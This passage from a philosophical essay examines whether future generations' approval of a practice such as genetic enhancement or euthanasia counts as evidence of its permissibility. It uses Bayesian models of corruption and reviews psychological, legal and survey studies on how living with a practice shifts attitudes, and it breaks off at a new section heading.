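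Briggs also considers a scientist in a small town who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs concludes that the scientist should already be doubtful, though many people resist this conclusion. Similarly, if most people who reject a new medical technology later accept it for good reasons, someone who has just rejected one should be less sure of her judgment even before she has those reasons.

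### Deference to other people

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga treats a future self as one adviser among many, which makes his account easier to apply to descendants. He defines treating someone as an expert as adopting whatever opinion she turns out to have, and he thinks this is rarely reasonable. For example, we shouldn't defer completely to a weather forecaster who is drunk, and if a forecaster announces that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, we should conclude that she has lost her mind.

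Sometimes an adviser's judgement is excellent but she lacks information that we have. Elga's example is a forecaster who doesn't know that someone has been seeding the clouds. We should treat her as what he calls a guru, which means adopting the opinion she would hold if she also had our information:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Our descendants are like advisers who lack some of our information, because they won't remember life without the first practice. We should allow for this by asking what they would think if they did remember it, rather than by ignoring them. If they approve of an archive of street recordings mainly because they can't imagine an unwatched street, the answer may differ a good deal from what they actually think.

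Elga proposes that when we trust advisers only in part, we consider how likely each side was to be right before anyone examined the disputed question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. For example, if you expected your friend to be the mistaken one in 80 per cent of your hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80 per cent confident that she is mistaken when you disagree on a hot day. For enhancement, the circumstances might include forty years' experience of gene therapy and an industry that profits from it.

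Elga thinks a person's earlier and later opinions should constrain each other closely when the change between them was gradual, but much less after a conversion, which leaves the two selves with little common ground. A slippery slope can be gradual and still leave little common ground, since each generation may agree with the next about almost everything while the first and the tenth agree about very little. Small risks of losing sound judgement also add up. If each generation has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on, and it never returns once lost, the tenth has a 35 per cent chance of having it.

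Briggs's conditions compare a person's later opinions with what she now thinks each possible piece of evidence would show. Our descendants, unlike our future selves, may never have shared our view of what the evidence would show, so they and we could reason faultlessly from the same true evidence and still disagree. Even if we were certain that the first practice would not corrupt them, we would still need some reason to trust their starting assumptions. Van Fraassen's betting argument doesn't help here, because no single person places all the bets. Briggs defends the demand for consistency over time on the grounds that a person needs it to make plans, so her earlier and later selves should fit together better than two strangers. Our distant descendants are closer to strangers, though this has the advantage that they are less likely than our future selves to share our blind spots.

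Changes in values are even harder to fit into the framework. If our descendants come to care less about leaving their children's traits to chance, they may not have made the kind of error that Briggs's discount measures, yet we may have no reason to follow them. The discount applies only if there is something both generations can be right or wrong about, which Douglas's argument already assumes.

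### A model of possible corruption

A simple model can show how the risk of corruption affects the evidence. Suppose that uncorrupted descendants choose the further practice with probability *a* if it is permissible and *b* if it is not. Corrupted descendants choose it with probability *q* either way. If *c* is the chance that the first practice corrupts them, their choice is more likely when the practice is permissible than when it is not by a factor of:

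[(1 − c)a + cq] / [(1 − c)b + cq]

We multiply our original odds that the practice is permissible by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, to get the odds we should accept after learning of the choice.

The numbers in this example about gene therapy and enhancement are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose we start out 40 per cent confident that enhancement is permissible. Uncorrupted descendants would choose it 80 per cent of the time if it is permissible and 30 per cent of the time if it is not, while corrupted descendants would choose it 95 per cent of the time.

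| Chance of corruption beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Chance that enhancement is permissible, given the choice | Chance of corruption, given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.67 | 64% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 60% | 17% |
| 25% | 1.81 | 55% | 39% |
| 50% | 1.40 | 48% | 66% |
| 75% | 1.16 | 44% | 85% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 41% | 94% |

A small risk of corruption weakens the evidence only slightly. At 10 per cent, our descendants' choice still raises our confidence by 20 points, compared with 24 if there were no risk. But a risk of 50 per cent removes two-thirds of the increase, because corrupted descendants are more likely to make the choice, which makes it evidence of corruption too.

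An opponent of gene therapy therefore doesn't have to show that it would probably corrupt people. With these numbers, the choice makes enhancement more likely than not to be permissible only if the chance of corruption is below about 42 per cent. But the opponent can't use the risk of corruption to turn the choice into evidence against enhancement. The likelihood ratio stays above 1 as long as *a* is greater than *b* and corruption is not certain, as we should expect with an undercutting defeater.

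### When the further practice looks plainly wrong

The same formula applies to the slope from voluntary to involuntary euthanasia. Suppose we think there is a 1 per cent chance that involuntary euthanasia is permissible, and that if it is not, uncorrupted people would choose it 2 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the chance of corruption is 10 per cent and the other numbers are unchanged.

Out of 10,000 possible futures, the first practice corrupts descendants in 1,000, and they choose the further practice in 950 of these. Of the other 9,000, the further practice is permissible in 90, and descendants choose it in 72 of them. It is impermissible in 8,910, and they choose it by mistake in about 178. Descendants therefore choose it in about 1,200 futures, and they are corrupt in 79 per cent of those. Their choice raises the chance that the practice is permissible only from 1 per cent to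 about 7 per cent.

This supports Douglas's view that anyone who accepts the euthanasia forecast will probably conclude that something has corrupted our descendants. It also matches Elga's example of the eggplants, in which an absurd forecast discredits the forecaster. But the choice is still some evidence that the practice is permissible, with a likelihood ratio of about 7. That is higher than any in the table, because uncorrupted people would so rarely choose a practice like this if it were wrong. The practice is still unlikely to be permissible because we started out so sure that it was wrong. If there were no risk of corruption, the choice would raise the chance that the practice is permissible to 29 per cent.

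The model doesn't remove the circularity problem. If the preacher of 1845 had thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that Black citizens should hold office, the model would have led him to conclude that the voters who elected them were probably corrupt. But it does allow independent evidence about the judges to make a difference. Suppose the preacher had foreseen that people in a society without slavery would debate more freely and have less money at stake, and had therefore lowered the chance of corruption to 1 per cent. His forecast, which he had offered as a warning, should then have raised his confidence that Black citizens should hold office from 1 to 22 per cent, a large change but not enough to convert him.

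### What the model assumes

The model treats the descendants' choice as known and the descendants as a single judge. It also assumes that the first practice is equally likely to corrupt people whether or not the further practice is permissible, and that corrupted people are equally likely to choose the further practice either way.

The assumption about the chance of corruption could easily fail. Companies that sell enhancement might spend heavily on persuasion only if people wouldn't choose it on its merits. Suppose the chance of corruption is 10 per cent if enhancement is permissible and 90 per cent if it is not. With the other numbers from the gene therapy case, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.92, so the choice becomes weak evidence against enhancement, and our confidence that it is permissible drops from 40 to 38 per cent. The assumption could also fail in the opposite direction if living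 with a good practice makes people complacent and living with a bad one makes them vigilant. Corruption would then be more common where the further practice is permissible, and the choice would be better evidence than the table indicates.

Corrupted people may also retain some of their judgement. An addict might drink whatever is in the house but still refuse petrol. If corrupted descendants choose the further practice 97 per cent of the time when it is permissible and 90 per cent of the time when it is not, their choosing it favours permissibility by a likelihood ratio of 1.08 even if they are certain to be corrupted, though this makes little difference in practice.

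The direction of corruption matters much more. In the table, corrupted people nearly always choose enhancement. Suppose instead that an early gene therapy disaster might have left people irrationally afraid of it, so that they would choose enhancement only 5 per cent of the time. Even with a 50 per cent risk of this corruption, a choice to enhance raises our confidence to 62 per cent, compared with 48 per cent in the table. People who might be biased against a practice but adopt it anyway have probably overcome the bias or never had it. So an opponent has to show that the first practice would bias people towards the further one, not just that it would make them worse at thinking about it.

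### The future without the first practice

So far we have considered only the future in which we adopt the first practice. Douglas raises an objection to his own argument. If we refuse gene therapy, our descendants may refuse enhancement. If descendants' choices are evidence, that refusal should count as well, and the two verdicts might cancel out.

He first replies that we can't learn from a slippery slope argument what our descendants would do if we refused the first practice. They might be as likely to adopt the further practice as not, in which case we would have no verdict to weigh against the one they would reach if we allowed the first. This is true of some slopes, but people who make these arguments generally want to refuse the first practice because they think refusing it would make the further one much less likely.

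A better version of the reply would question what the refusal shows, since people can refrain from something without ever having considered it, whereas approving it requires a decision. People who have never had street cameras have no recordings to archive, so we can't infer their beliefs from the lack of an archive. Without gene therapy, enhancement may be impossible, and few people may have thought about it.

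Douglas's second reply is that descendants without experience of the first practice would be no better informed than we are, so their verdict deserves less weight. This is mostly right, although they would have had more time to think and could have watched what happened in other countries. Suppose that descendants with experience judge correctly 80 per cent of the time and those without it 60 per cent, independently of each other. Suppose also that the experienced group would approve of enhancement and the inexperienced group would reject it. If we start from an even chance that enhancement is permissible, the two verdicts together raise the odds to 8 to 3, so we should be about 73 per cent confident that it is.

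The reply is weaker when growing up on a path leads people to approve of it. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that people come to endorse whatever they grew up with, and that each group would then endorse its own path 95 per cent of the time. In that case, both groups would endorse their own paths 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 22 per cent if they judged the question on its merits. So when we predict that each group will endorse its own path, the chance that upbringing explains this rises from 25 to 58 per cent, and our confidence in enhancement falls from 73 to 60 per cent. If we were sure that upbringing explained both verdicts, our confidence would return to 50 per cent.

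Even if each group approves of its own practice, one of them may have learned something. People who can read are glad they can, and people in a society without writing might be content too, but that doesn't make the readers' opinion worthless. Still, we can't rely on approval alone. John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we compare two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. Some members of the original group may still be alive to make the comparison. If those who remember life before gene therapy reach the same view of enhancement as those who don't, upbringing is less likely to explain that view.

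### Manufactured consent

Writers on paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good, have faced the same difficulty. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter argued that a person's consent can justify such interference, even if it comes afterwards. Someone whose friends took away his car keys when he was drunk may thank them in the morning. But if his friends had instead given him a brain implant that makes people grateful for implants, his thanks would not justify what they did, because the implant would have caused his gratitude.

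Consent and evidence fail here for different reasons. Consent matters to Carter because it is the person's own permission, and the permission the implant produced isn't really his. His gratitude fails as evidence because he would have been grateful whatever his friends had done, and the approval of citizens whom a government has drugged fails for the same reason. The distinction matters for slippery slopes because our descendants are mostly different people from those the first practice harms and can't give permission on their behalf, so even their most authentic approval can only be evidence.

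Few real cases are as clear as the implant, since almost every opinion has causes in a person's upbringing. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that part of what is good for a child is to fulfil his own interests, but parents who want what is good for him help to create those interests by how they raise him. A boy might be equally glad to have been raised to love music or to love farming, so his parents, like those of Harman's deaf child, can't decide by predicting his approval.

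Feinberg avoided the circularity by starting with what parents don't create. A child has a temperament and some talents from the beginning, and parents can respond to these while keeping as many options open as they reasonably can. Something similar may be possible for a society. The first practice doesn't create people's dislike of pain or their need for company, so if descendants approve of the further practice because it relieves pain, we can recognise their reason and check it. If they approve because it suits tastes that the first practice gave them, we learn only that the further practice suits those tastes.

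Plastic trees are a more extreme case. In 1972, Los Angeles had them on the median strip of a boulevard. Martin Krieger's *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973) concluded that there was probably "very little wrong with them", because much more could be done with such things to make people feel they were experiencing nature. Krieger argued that people learn to want rare natural places, and that public policy could teach them to want places cheaper to provide. If such a policy worked, children who grew up among plastic trees might see no reason to replace them with real ones.

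Legal Planet's *Plastic Trees Revisited* (2009) describes the dispute that followed, in which the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the philosopher Mark Sagoff discussed whether we should preserve nature only for its usefulness to people or for some other value. The answer affects how we should treat the children's approval. If trees matter only for the feelings they give people, the children's contentment is part of what makes plastic trees acceptable, even though a policy produced it. But children who grow up among real trees will presumably be content too, so we would have to compare how content each group is and what the trees cost. If real trees have some further value, the children's contentment is almost no evidence about whether to replace them, because the policy would have produced it whether or not anything valuable had been lost.

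### Many judges with one cause

Descendants may number in the billions, but their agreement is strong evidence only if they reached their judgments independently. Elga gives the example of 99 people whom you regard as your equals at arithmetic. If they independently work out a sum and all reach the same answer, you should accept it, even if your own answer was different. Without independence, counting more people who agree is like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

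Descendants who have lived with the same practice are somewhat like the newspaper copies, because they may have attended similar schools and read the same studies. This limits the value of their agreement even if nothing has corrupted them. If a billion of them think enhancement is safe because of the same large trial, their agreement adds little to the evidence from that trial. Their agreement can be worth even less when the practice may have corrupted them as a group, because the corruption would explain why they agree.

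The model can show how much less. Suppose the first practice corrupts either everyone or no one, with a 10 per cent chance that it corrupts everyone. We consult *n* descendants, and all of them approve of enhancement. Given whether they are corrupt and whether enhancement is permissible, each judges independently, with the same probabilities as in the gene therapy case. The likelihood ratio is then:

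[(1 − c)aⁿ + cqⁿ] / [(1 − c)bⁿ + cqⁿ]

| Descendants consulted, all approving | Likelihood ratio | Chance that enhancement is permissible | Chance of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.23 | 60% | 17% |
| 4 | 5.07 | 77% | 35% |
| 20 | 1.29 | 46% | 90% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 40% | over 99% |

The first four approvals strengthen the evidence that enhancement is permissible, but each one after that weakens it. Uncorrupted people would approve only 80 per cent of the time even if enhancement were permissible, so twenty of them would hardly ever be unanimous. Twenty corrupted people would be unanimous about a third of the time. By the fiftieth approval we can be almost certain that the group is corrupt, and we are about as unsure whether enhancement is permissible as we were before asking anyone. Without the risk of corruption, four approvals would have made us 97 per cent confident and twenty would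 have removed practically all doubt. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) found the same pattern when witnesses all identify the same suspect. If there is even a small chance that something has biased the whole identity parade, unanimous identifications eventually stop being convincing.

Some disagreement among descendants is reassuring. If 80 out of 100 approved of enhancement and the rest objected, this is what we should expect of uncorrupted people judging a permissible practice, whereas corrupted people would approve almost unanimously. But this inference depends on how much we expect well-informed people to disagree. Nearly everyone today thinks slavery is wrong, and this is no sign of corruption, because we should expect good judges to agree when the answer is so clear. Unanimity is suspicious mainly on questions hard enough that we would expect good judges to disagree.

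Consulting more varied descendants helps if their opinions don't all have the same cause. If people in one country approve of enhancement because a single company dominates their news, approval from a country with a different press would be nearly independent evidence. But if gene therapy itself distorts how people think about enhancement, every country that has adopted it will share the distortion. Consulting later generations in the same society would help even less, since each generation learns its view of the practice largely from the one before.

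## Studies of how practices change the attitudes of those who live with them

Living with a practice may teach our descendants about it or merely accustom them to it. Either could make them more willing to accept the further practice, but their acceptance is good evidence only if they have learned something. So when a study finds that people's attitudes changed, we need to know whether they would have changed in the same way if the practice had been a bad one.

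Experiments can test, over short periods, whether people's attitudes toward something change without their learning more about it. If researchers change only how common or familiar it is, participants who come to see it differently can't have learned anything about its merits. But for the same reason, these experiments can't show how much people learn outside the laboratory. In studies of real practices, it's hard to separate the effects of learning about a practice from those of getting used to it, because both happen at the same time.

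### How one decision affects the next

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, describe a slippery slope argument as a prediction that people will re-evaluate an outcome they now reject and come to find it acceptable. Douglas needs this kind of slope, because people who re-evaluate the further practice have changed their beliefs about it. Corner and colleagues propose that, because most everyday concepts have no sharp boundary, people classify a new case partly by how much it resembles cases they have already classified. Once they accept a borderline case, the next case is closer to one they have already accepted.

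They tested this on psychology students at Cardiff University. The students read that the Finnish government protects land with an unusually high number of large animal species. It had refused to protect two places, with 114 and 149 species, and had protected two others, with 224 and 259. One group of 15 students also read that it had protected a place with 194 species, and another group of 15 read that it had protected one with 218. Both groups then decided whether a place with 179 species should qualify. Eleven students in the first group said yes, and none in the second did. The groups differed because 179 is closer to 194 than to the number for any place the government had refused, but closer to 149 than to 218.

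Corner's doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (2008), reported a version in which 40 students each decided twice, first after reading about the place with 218 species and again after reading about the one with 194. Only a minority said yes the first time, but half did the second time, and nobody switched from yes to no. So a slippery slope doesn't require a new generation, because the same person's judgment can shift.

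The place with 179 species was the same for every group, so the students had not learned anything about its wildlife. Their judgments were still reasonable, because the government decides where this line falls, and another of its decisions is good evidence of where that is. This reasoning becomes a problem when people apply it to a moral question. If our descendants accept enhancement because it resembles treatments we permitted, their view comes from our decision, and they would have reached it even if our decision had been a mistake.

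It isn't clear how often people do this with moral questions. *Slippery Slope Arguments* points out that the number of species made similarity easy to measure, whereas moral similarity depends on who is judging. Some American opponents of same-sex marriage predicted that it would lead to marriage between species, but the two seem similar only to someone who finds both unnatural. The students also had no opinion of their own about Finnish land to weigh against the precedents. By contrast, someone who thinks a doctor may end a life only with the patient's consent has a reason to stop there, even if the law already permits similar cases.

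### Slippage and belief in slippage

Two more groups of 15 students read the same facts but, instead of classifying anything, rated a housing association's argument that protecting the fifth place would lead to protecting the one with 179 species as well. The average rating was 4 when the fifth place had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. The students therefore found the argument more convincing in the condition where other students had actually slipped. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) added that participants' confidence in their own classifications predicted how strong they found such arguments.

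This gives some reason to trust people's sense of which slopes are slippery. But most psychological research on slippery slope arguments measures only whether people find them convincing. In another experiment by Corner and colleagues, 60 students rated the arguments as stronger when the predicted outcome was more likely or more unpleasant. In *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change*, Haigh, Wood and Stewart studied what listeners infer about the attitudes of someone who makes such an argument.

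The largest recent project, *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025), is also of this kind. It reports 15 studies with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. In each of the first four, between 200 and 276 Americans rated claims such as that one cookie tonight will lead to ten tomorrow and then to regaining 15 pounds. More conservative participants found the claims more logical or more likely, with standardised coefficients between 0.16 and 0.31, where 0 would mean no relationship. Political extremity made no consistent difference. Anderson and colleagues attribute conservatives' higher ratings to their greater reliance on intuition.

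These findings bear on who faces Douglas's objection, because people who readily believe that one practice will lead others to approve of the next have more predicted approval to explain away. The findings don't show whether anyone who eats one cookie goes on to eat ten.

### Concepts that widen as cases grow rare

People's standards can also shift when nobody tells them how to classify anything. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier classified as not blue. In follow-up experiments, the shift still occurred when the researchers told participants that blue dots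 would become rarer, and when they offered $10 to the most consistent participants.

In the last of their seven experiments, the researchers asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to divide the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant described as a remedy for itching that would in fact make them itch. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while those who saw a steady mixture did not.

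The ambiguous proposals were no worse at the end than at the beginning. The change depended only on what else the students had been reading, so it would have occurred whether or not the proposals deserved rejection. This doesn't show which standard was right. The stricter students may have been overreacting, or they may have started to notice faults they had missed while reading worse proposals. Levari and colleagues discuss the recent widening of concepts such as bullying and trauma but take no position on whether it is good or bad.

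If the effect carries over to social practices, it will not always make people more permissive. Suppose gene therapy leads to many interventions that almost everyone approves of, such as cures for fatal diseases. Clearly objectionable interventions would become a smaller share of the total, and people might judge borderline ones more harshly, as the students did. The effect could reverse if the first practice made objectionable cases more common. In one experiment with 22 participants, the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent for some of them, and these people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, people surrounded by serious wrongs might stop noticing lesser ones, as those who warn of slippery slopes fear. But Levari and colleagues tested the effect of rising prevalence only with dots.

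Later research suggests the effect is less universal than it first seemed. In visual search, where people hunt for a target such as a weapon in a scan, they usually become less likely to call an ambiguous item a target as targets become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that this conflicts with the earlier result. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that researchers have found the widening effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's. The effect also shrinks or disappears if the rare category comes to include more extreme examples. In their own simulation, a small neural network trained on a changing sequence of cases shifted the opposite way, towards the more common category, so learning from a sequence does not by itself produce the effect. They add that it is unclear whether the shift lasts or depends on what a person has just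 seen. This uncertainty matters a great deal for slippery slopes because they take years or generations.

The shift in the ethics experiment also occurred in the middle of the range. This suggests that changes in what people are used to would affect their view of enhancement more than their view of killing patients who want to live. Unfortunately, Douglas's argument would otherwise be most useful in cases like enhancement.

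### Treating what exists as good

Whichever practice is adopted first might also gain approval simply by existing. *The existence bias* (Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall, 2009) reported five studies in which people seemed to treat existence as evidence of goodness. Participants preferred an arrangement when they believed it was already in place. They thought better of an event after imagining it, because imagining it made it seem more likely. They also found a shape more attractive when told it was more common. The researchers chose what to describe as existing or common, so differences in merit can't explain the results.

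The effect is stronger when people believe a practice is older. People thought better of acupuncture when they read that it had existed for longer. The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* quotes the researchers' warning that age may lend legitimacy even to torture. Crandall and colleagues tested this in *Status quo framing increases support for torture* (2009). They told some Americans that torture in interrogations was new and others that it had been used for more than 40 years. Support was higher among those told it was old.

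This habit often has some merit in ordinary life. People tend to abandon arrangements that work badly, so a practice's survival may be some evidence that it works. But this reasoning is weak when those who suffer from a practice have no power to end it, as with torture or slavery.

The bias weakens Douglas's argument less than it seems to. The descendants he describes already have gene therapy when they decide about enhancement, which doesn't exist yet. A bias towards what exists should lead them to keep gene therapy and refuse enhancement. If they choose enhancement anyway, their choice is stronger evidence. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) supports this reading by linking the bias to how strongly a person resists change. In a reanalysis of earlier data, the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified more with the Republican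 Party.

Once the descendants adopt enhancement, the bias shifts in its favor and, like attachment, makes their approval weaker evidence. It is also one source of self-endorsement, in which people approve of whichever path they are on.

### What people infer from the law

A first practice usually begins with a legal decision, and Volokh's 2003 article is the fullest account of how one such decision can lead to another. Only some of his mechanisms change what anyone believes about the further practice:

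| Mechanism | How the first decision leads to the second | Do people change their view of the further practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | The first decision pays for part of the second | No |
| Multi-peaked preferences | The first decision creates a compromise that some voters like less than either extreme | No |
| Altered attitudes | People take the law as a guide to what is right | Yes |
| Tolerance of small changes | Each step seems too small to be worth resisting | Not necessarily |
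| Political power | The first decision strengthens one side or weakens the other | No |
| Political momentum | An early victory makes one side look likely to win again | No |

Cameras on street lamps illustrated the first of these, and Corner and colleagues illustrate the second with identity cards. Some people would prefer to have no cards, but would rather have compulsory cards than a voluntary scheme that is expensive and covers only part of the population. Suppose 20 per cent of voters think this way. Another 40 per cent like compulsory cards best and no cards least, 15 per cent like voluntary cards best and compulsory ones least, and 25 per cent like no cards best and compulsory ones least. A proposal to introduce voluntary cards passes with 55 per cent of the vote, and a later proposal to make them compulsory passes with 60 per cent. Yet 60 per cent of the same voters preferred no cards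 to compulsory ones throughout. Anyone who inferred from the final vote that most people had come to believe in compulsory cards would be wrong.

Altered attitudes are the mechanism that matters most for Douglas's argument, and researchers looked for them when the United States legalised same-sex marriage. Tankard and Paluck's 2017 paper, *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, distinguishes a person's own attitude from a perceived norm, which is what the person thinks other people approve of. In an experiment before the Supreme Court ruled in June 2015, Tankard and Paluck told some participants that a favourable ruling was likely. This raised both perceived support for same-sex marriage and participants' own support. They also surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real ruling. After it, people thought that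 other Americans were more supportive than before, but their own attitudes did not change.

The survey is the better guide to what happens when the law really changes, and it supports only part of Volokh's account. People did take the ruling as information, but about one another's views. They could draw this inference without knowing whether same-sex marriage was a good thing, and they might have drawn it from a bad ruling too. Perceived norms affect what people do, so a society could adopt a further practice that few of its members privately believe in, because everyone overestimates how much everyone else approves of it. The survey covered only a short period, however, and attitudes may take longer to follow norms.

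In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues analysed about a million responses, collected over 12 years, to online tests of attitudes to gay people. The tests covered explicit bias, which people report about themselves, and implicit bias, which researchers infer from how quickly people pair words and images. Both kinds were already declining before states legalised same-sex marriage, and both declined faster afterwards. But in states that had never legalised it themselves, bias increased after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide.

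These results conflict with Tankard and Paluck's less directly than they may seem to. Ofosu and colleagues measured attitudes to gay people rather than to marriage, over years rather than months, and in an unrepresentative sample of volunteers. States also chose when to legalise, so something else, such as a change in local opinion, could have caused both the law and the faster decline.

The increase in bias is the more useful result for judging slippery-slope arguments. People who saw the change as imposed by outsiders seem to have reacted against it. If legal approval simply led people to approve, the ruling should have had the same effect everywhere. So whether a first practice makes people more or less accepting may depend on how it came about, and an opponent who predicts that legalisation will make them more accepting has to explain why it won't provoke a similar backlash.

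A larger sample also could not show whether the faster decline was learning. After legalisation, people heard an official endorsement, but they also met married gay couples and saw that the harms some had predicted did not follow. They would have heard the endorsement even if same-sex marriage were a bad thing, but they would not have had the same experience of its effects. Most readers will regard a decline in antigay bias as moral progress, but that judgement does not come from the data, since someone who thought same-sex marriage wrong could accept every figure and describe the same decline as corruption.

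### The Dutch surveys of deaths

The best-known evidence about a real slope comes from the Netherlands. Dutch courts began to tolerate euthanasia under certain conditions in the 1970s and 1980s, and a law that permits it came into force in 2002. Since 1990, researchers have repeatedly drawn samples of death certificates and sent anonymous questionnaires to the doctors who attended the deaths. They ask whether the doctor gave drugs with the explicit intention of hastening death, and whether the patient had explicitly requested it. Van der Heide and colleagues brought together the first six rounds in *End-of-Life Decisions in the Netherlands over 25 Years* (2017):

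| Year | Euthanasia, as a share of all deaths | Ending life without explicit request, as a share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 1995 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 2001 | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 2010 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In the Netherlands, the share of deaths in which doctors ended a patient's life without an explicit request (last column) fell by more than half while euthanasia became much more common. If permitting voluntary euthanasia makes doctors more willing to kill patients who have not asked, that share should have risen. Similar surveys in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, put the share at 3.2 per cent in 1998, four years before Belgium legalised euthanasia, and at 1.7 per cent in 2013. The practice was more common in Flanders before legalisation than in the Netherlands at any point in the series.

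Critics such as John Keown have drawn the opposite conclusion from the first round. The 1990 figure represents about 1,000 deaths in a single year, in a country that had already tolerated euthanasia for some time, and they regard this as slippage that had already taken place. But nobody ran a comparable survey before toleration began, so neither critics nor defenders can show whether the rate had risen by 1990.

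The two sides also disagree about what the category contains. Most of these patients were close to death and could no longer express a wish, and in more than half of the early cases the doctor had some information about what the patient had wanted. These are mainly cases of non-voluntary euthanasia, so they provide little evidence about the involuntary kind that Douglas discusses. Critics also suspect that some doctors now hasten death without a request under the name of deep sedation until death. The surveys count such sedation separately, and it rose from about 8 per cent of deaths in 2005 to 18 per cent in 2015. If a small fraction of the doctors who used it intended to hasten death without a request, the decline in the last column could be partly an artefact. The questionnaires can't rule this out because they rely on doctors' accounts of their own intentions.

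Meanwhile, the rules have expanded to cover more patients. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia, and since 2024 the government has allowed doctors to end the lives of terminally ill children under 12 who are suffering unbearably. People who forecast in the 1980s that euthanasia would spread to new groups of patients were right, but the surveys offer little support for the forecast of more killing without request. These different results are a reason to state forecasts precisely. Helgesson and colleagues note that a slippery slope argument becomes irrefutable if there is no comparable situation to collect data from. An argument that predicts only that things will get worse can be just as hard to refute.

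The surveys are also limited for Douglas's purposes because they record what doctors did, not what anyone believed. The decline may have occurred because doctors came to take consent more seriously, perhaps because patients could now discuss euthanasia openly and early. The practice would then have strengthened doctors' respect for the distinction that opponents expected it to erode. But doctors may instead have feared prosecution under clearer rules, which would have changed their conduct but not their judgement.

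### In vitro fertilisation

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. IVF had faced strong opposition before then. A 1969 Harris poll is widely reported to have found that most Americans thought the technique was against God's will. In 1971 the physician and ethicist Leon Kass argued that it would be an unethical experiment on the child, because nobody could know in advance that it was safe.

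Within weeks of Louise Brown's birth, when she was still the only child born through IVF, Gallup found that 60 per cent of Americans favoured the technique and 28 per cent opposed it. In 2024, 82 per cent told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but opinion clearly changed a great deal, and much of the change seems to have happened before anyone could have got used to the practice. News of a healthy baby explains such an early change more plausibly than habit does, although opinion may have been softening during the 1970s anyway.

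People could test Kass's objection about safety by living with IVF, and they have done so through more than ten million births. They couldn't test the objection that IVF usually involves creating embryos that nobody will use, because healthy births can't show whether it is wrong to destroy an embryo. Americans are still divided on that question. In the same 2024 poll, 49 per cent said that destroying embryos left over from IVF was morally acceptable and 43 per cent said that it was wrong.

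If people had simply become used to IVF and everything that goes with it, we might expect them to have become used to the treatment of unused embryos too. They haven't, which is some evidence that experience changed their minds where it gave them relevant information. The evidence is modest because there is no matching poll from 1978, and some respondents may never have thought about the unused embryos before the pollster asked. Abortion politics may also have kept people concerned about embryos when they would otherwise have become less so. Still, we should expect this pattern if descendants' approval is stronger evidence against factual objections than against moral ones that don't depend on outcomes.

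### Separating learning from habituation

None of these studies varies both how familiar a practice is and how well it turns out, which we would need to estimate how much weight descendants' approval deserves. An ideal study would introduce a practice in two groups of towns, where it went well in one group and badly in the other. Suppose that 30 per cent of people in each group approved of a more extreme version at the start, and that after ten years 60 per cent approve where the practice went well and 45 per cent where it went badly. The 15-point rise where it went badly must have some cause other than good results, such as habit. But approval is more common where the practice went well, by a ratio of 4 to 3. That ratio measures how much we can learn from a typical resident's approval. If approval had risen equally in both groups, we could learn nothing from it, however large the rise.

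Nobody could run this study on euthanasia or gene therapy, but there are rough substitutes in history. Americans lived with Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, for nearly 14 years and then repealed it. Doctors in many countries performed lobotomies, operations that cut connections in the brain to treat mental illness, and largely gave them up after the harm became clear and drugs became available as an alternative. Such reversals show that people don't always come to accept a practice they live with, at least when it fails in ways they can see. They don't show how often people come to accept practices whose failures are hard to see, because people would have kept those practices.

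Even the ideal study would depend on a moral judgement it could not test, because the researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a town where the practice went well. For a medical treatment, they could count deaths and recoveries, and almost everyone would accept that measure. For embryo selection, one side might count the healthy children and the other the discarded embryos, so they would classify the towns differently. The researchers could report how attitudes had responded to each kind of outcome, but not which response was an improvement.

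## Deferring to future moral judgement

Douglas's argument deals with one slope at a time. But if our descendants' approval of enhancement is evidence about enhancement, their views on punishment, farming or inheritance should be evidence about those subjects too. This suggests a general policy of moral deference, under which we lean towards later generations' judgement of a moral question whenever we can predict it. We trust meteorologists largely because we can compare their past forecasts with the weather. To trust later generations in the same way, we would need to know how often they were right when they disagreed with earlier ones.

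### The inductive worry

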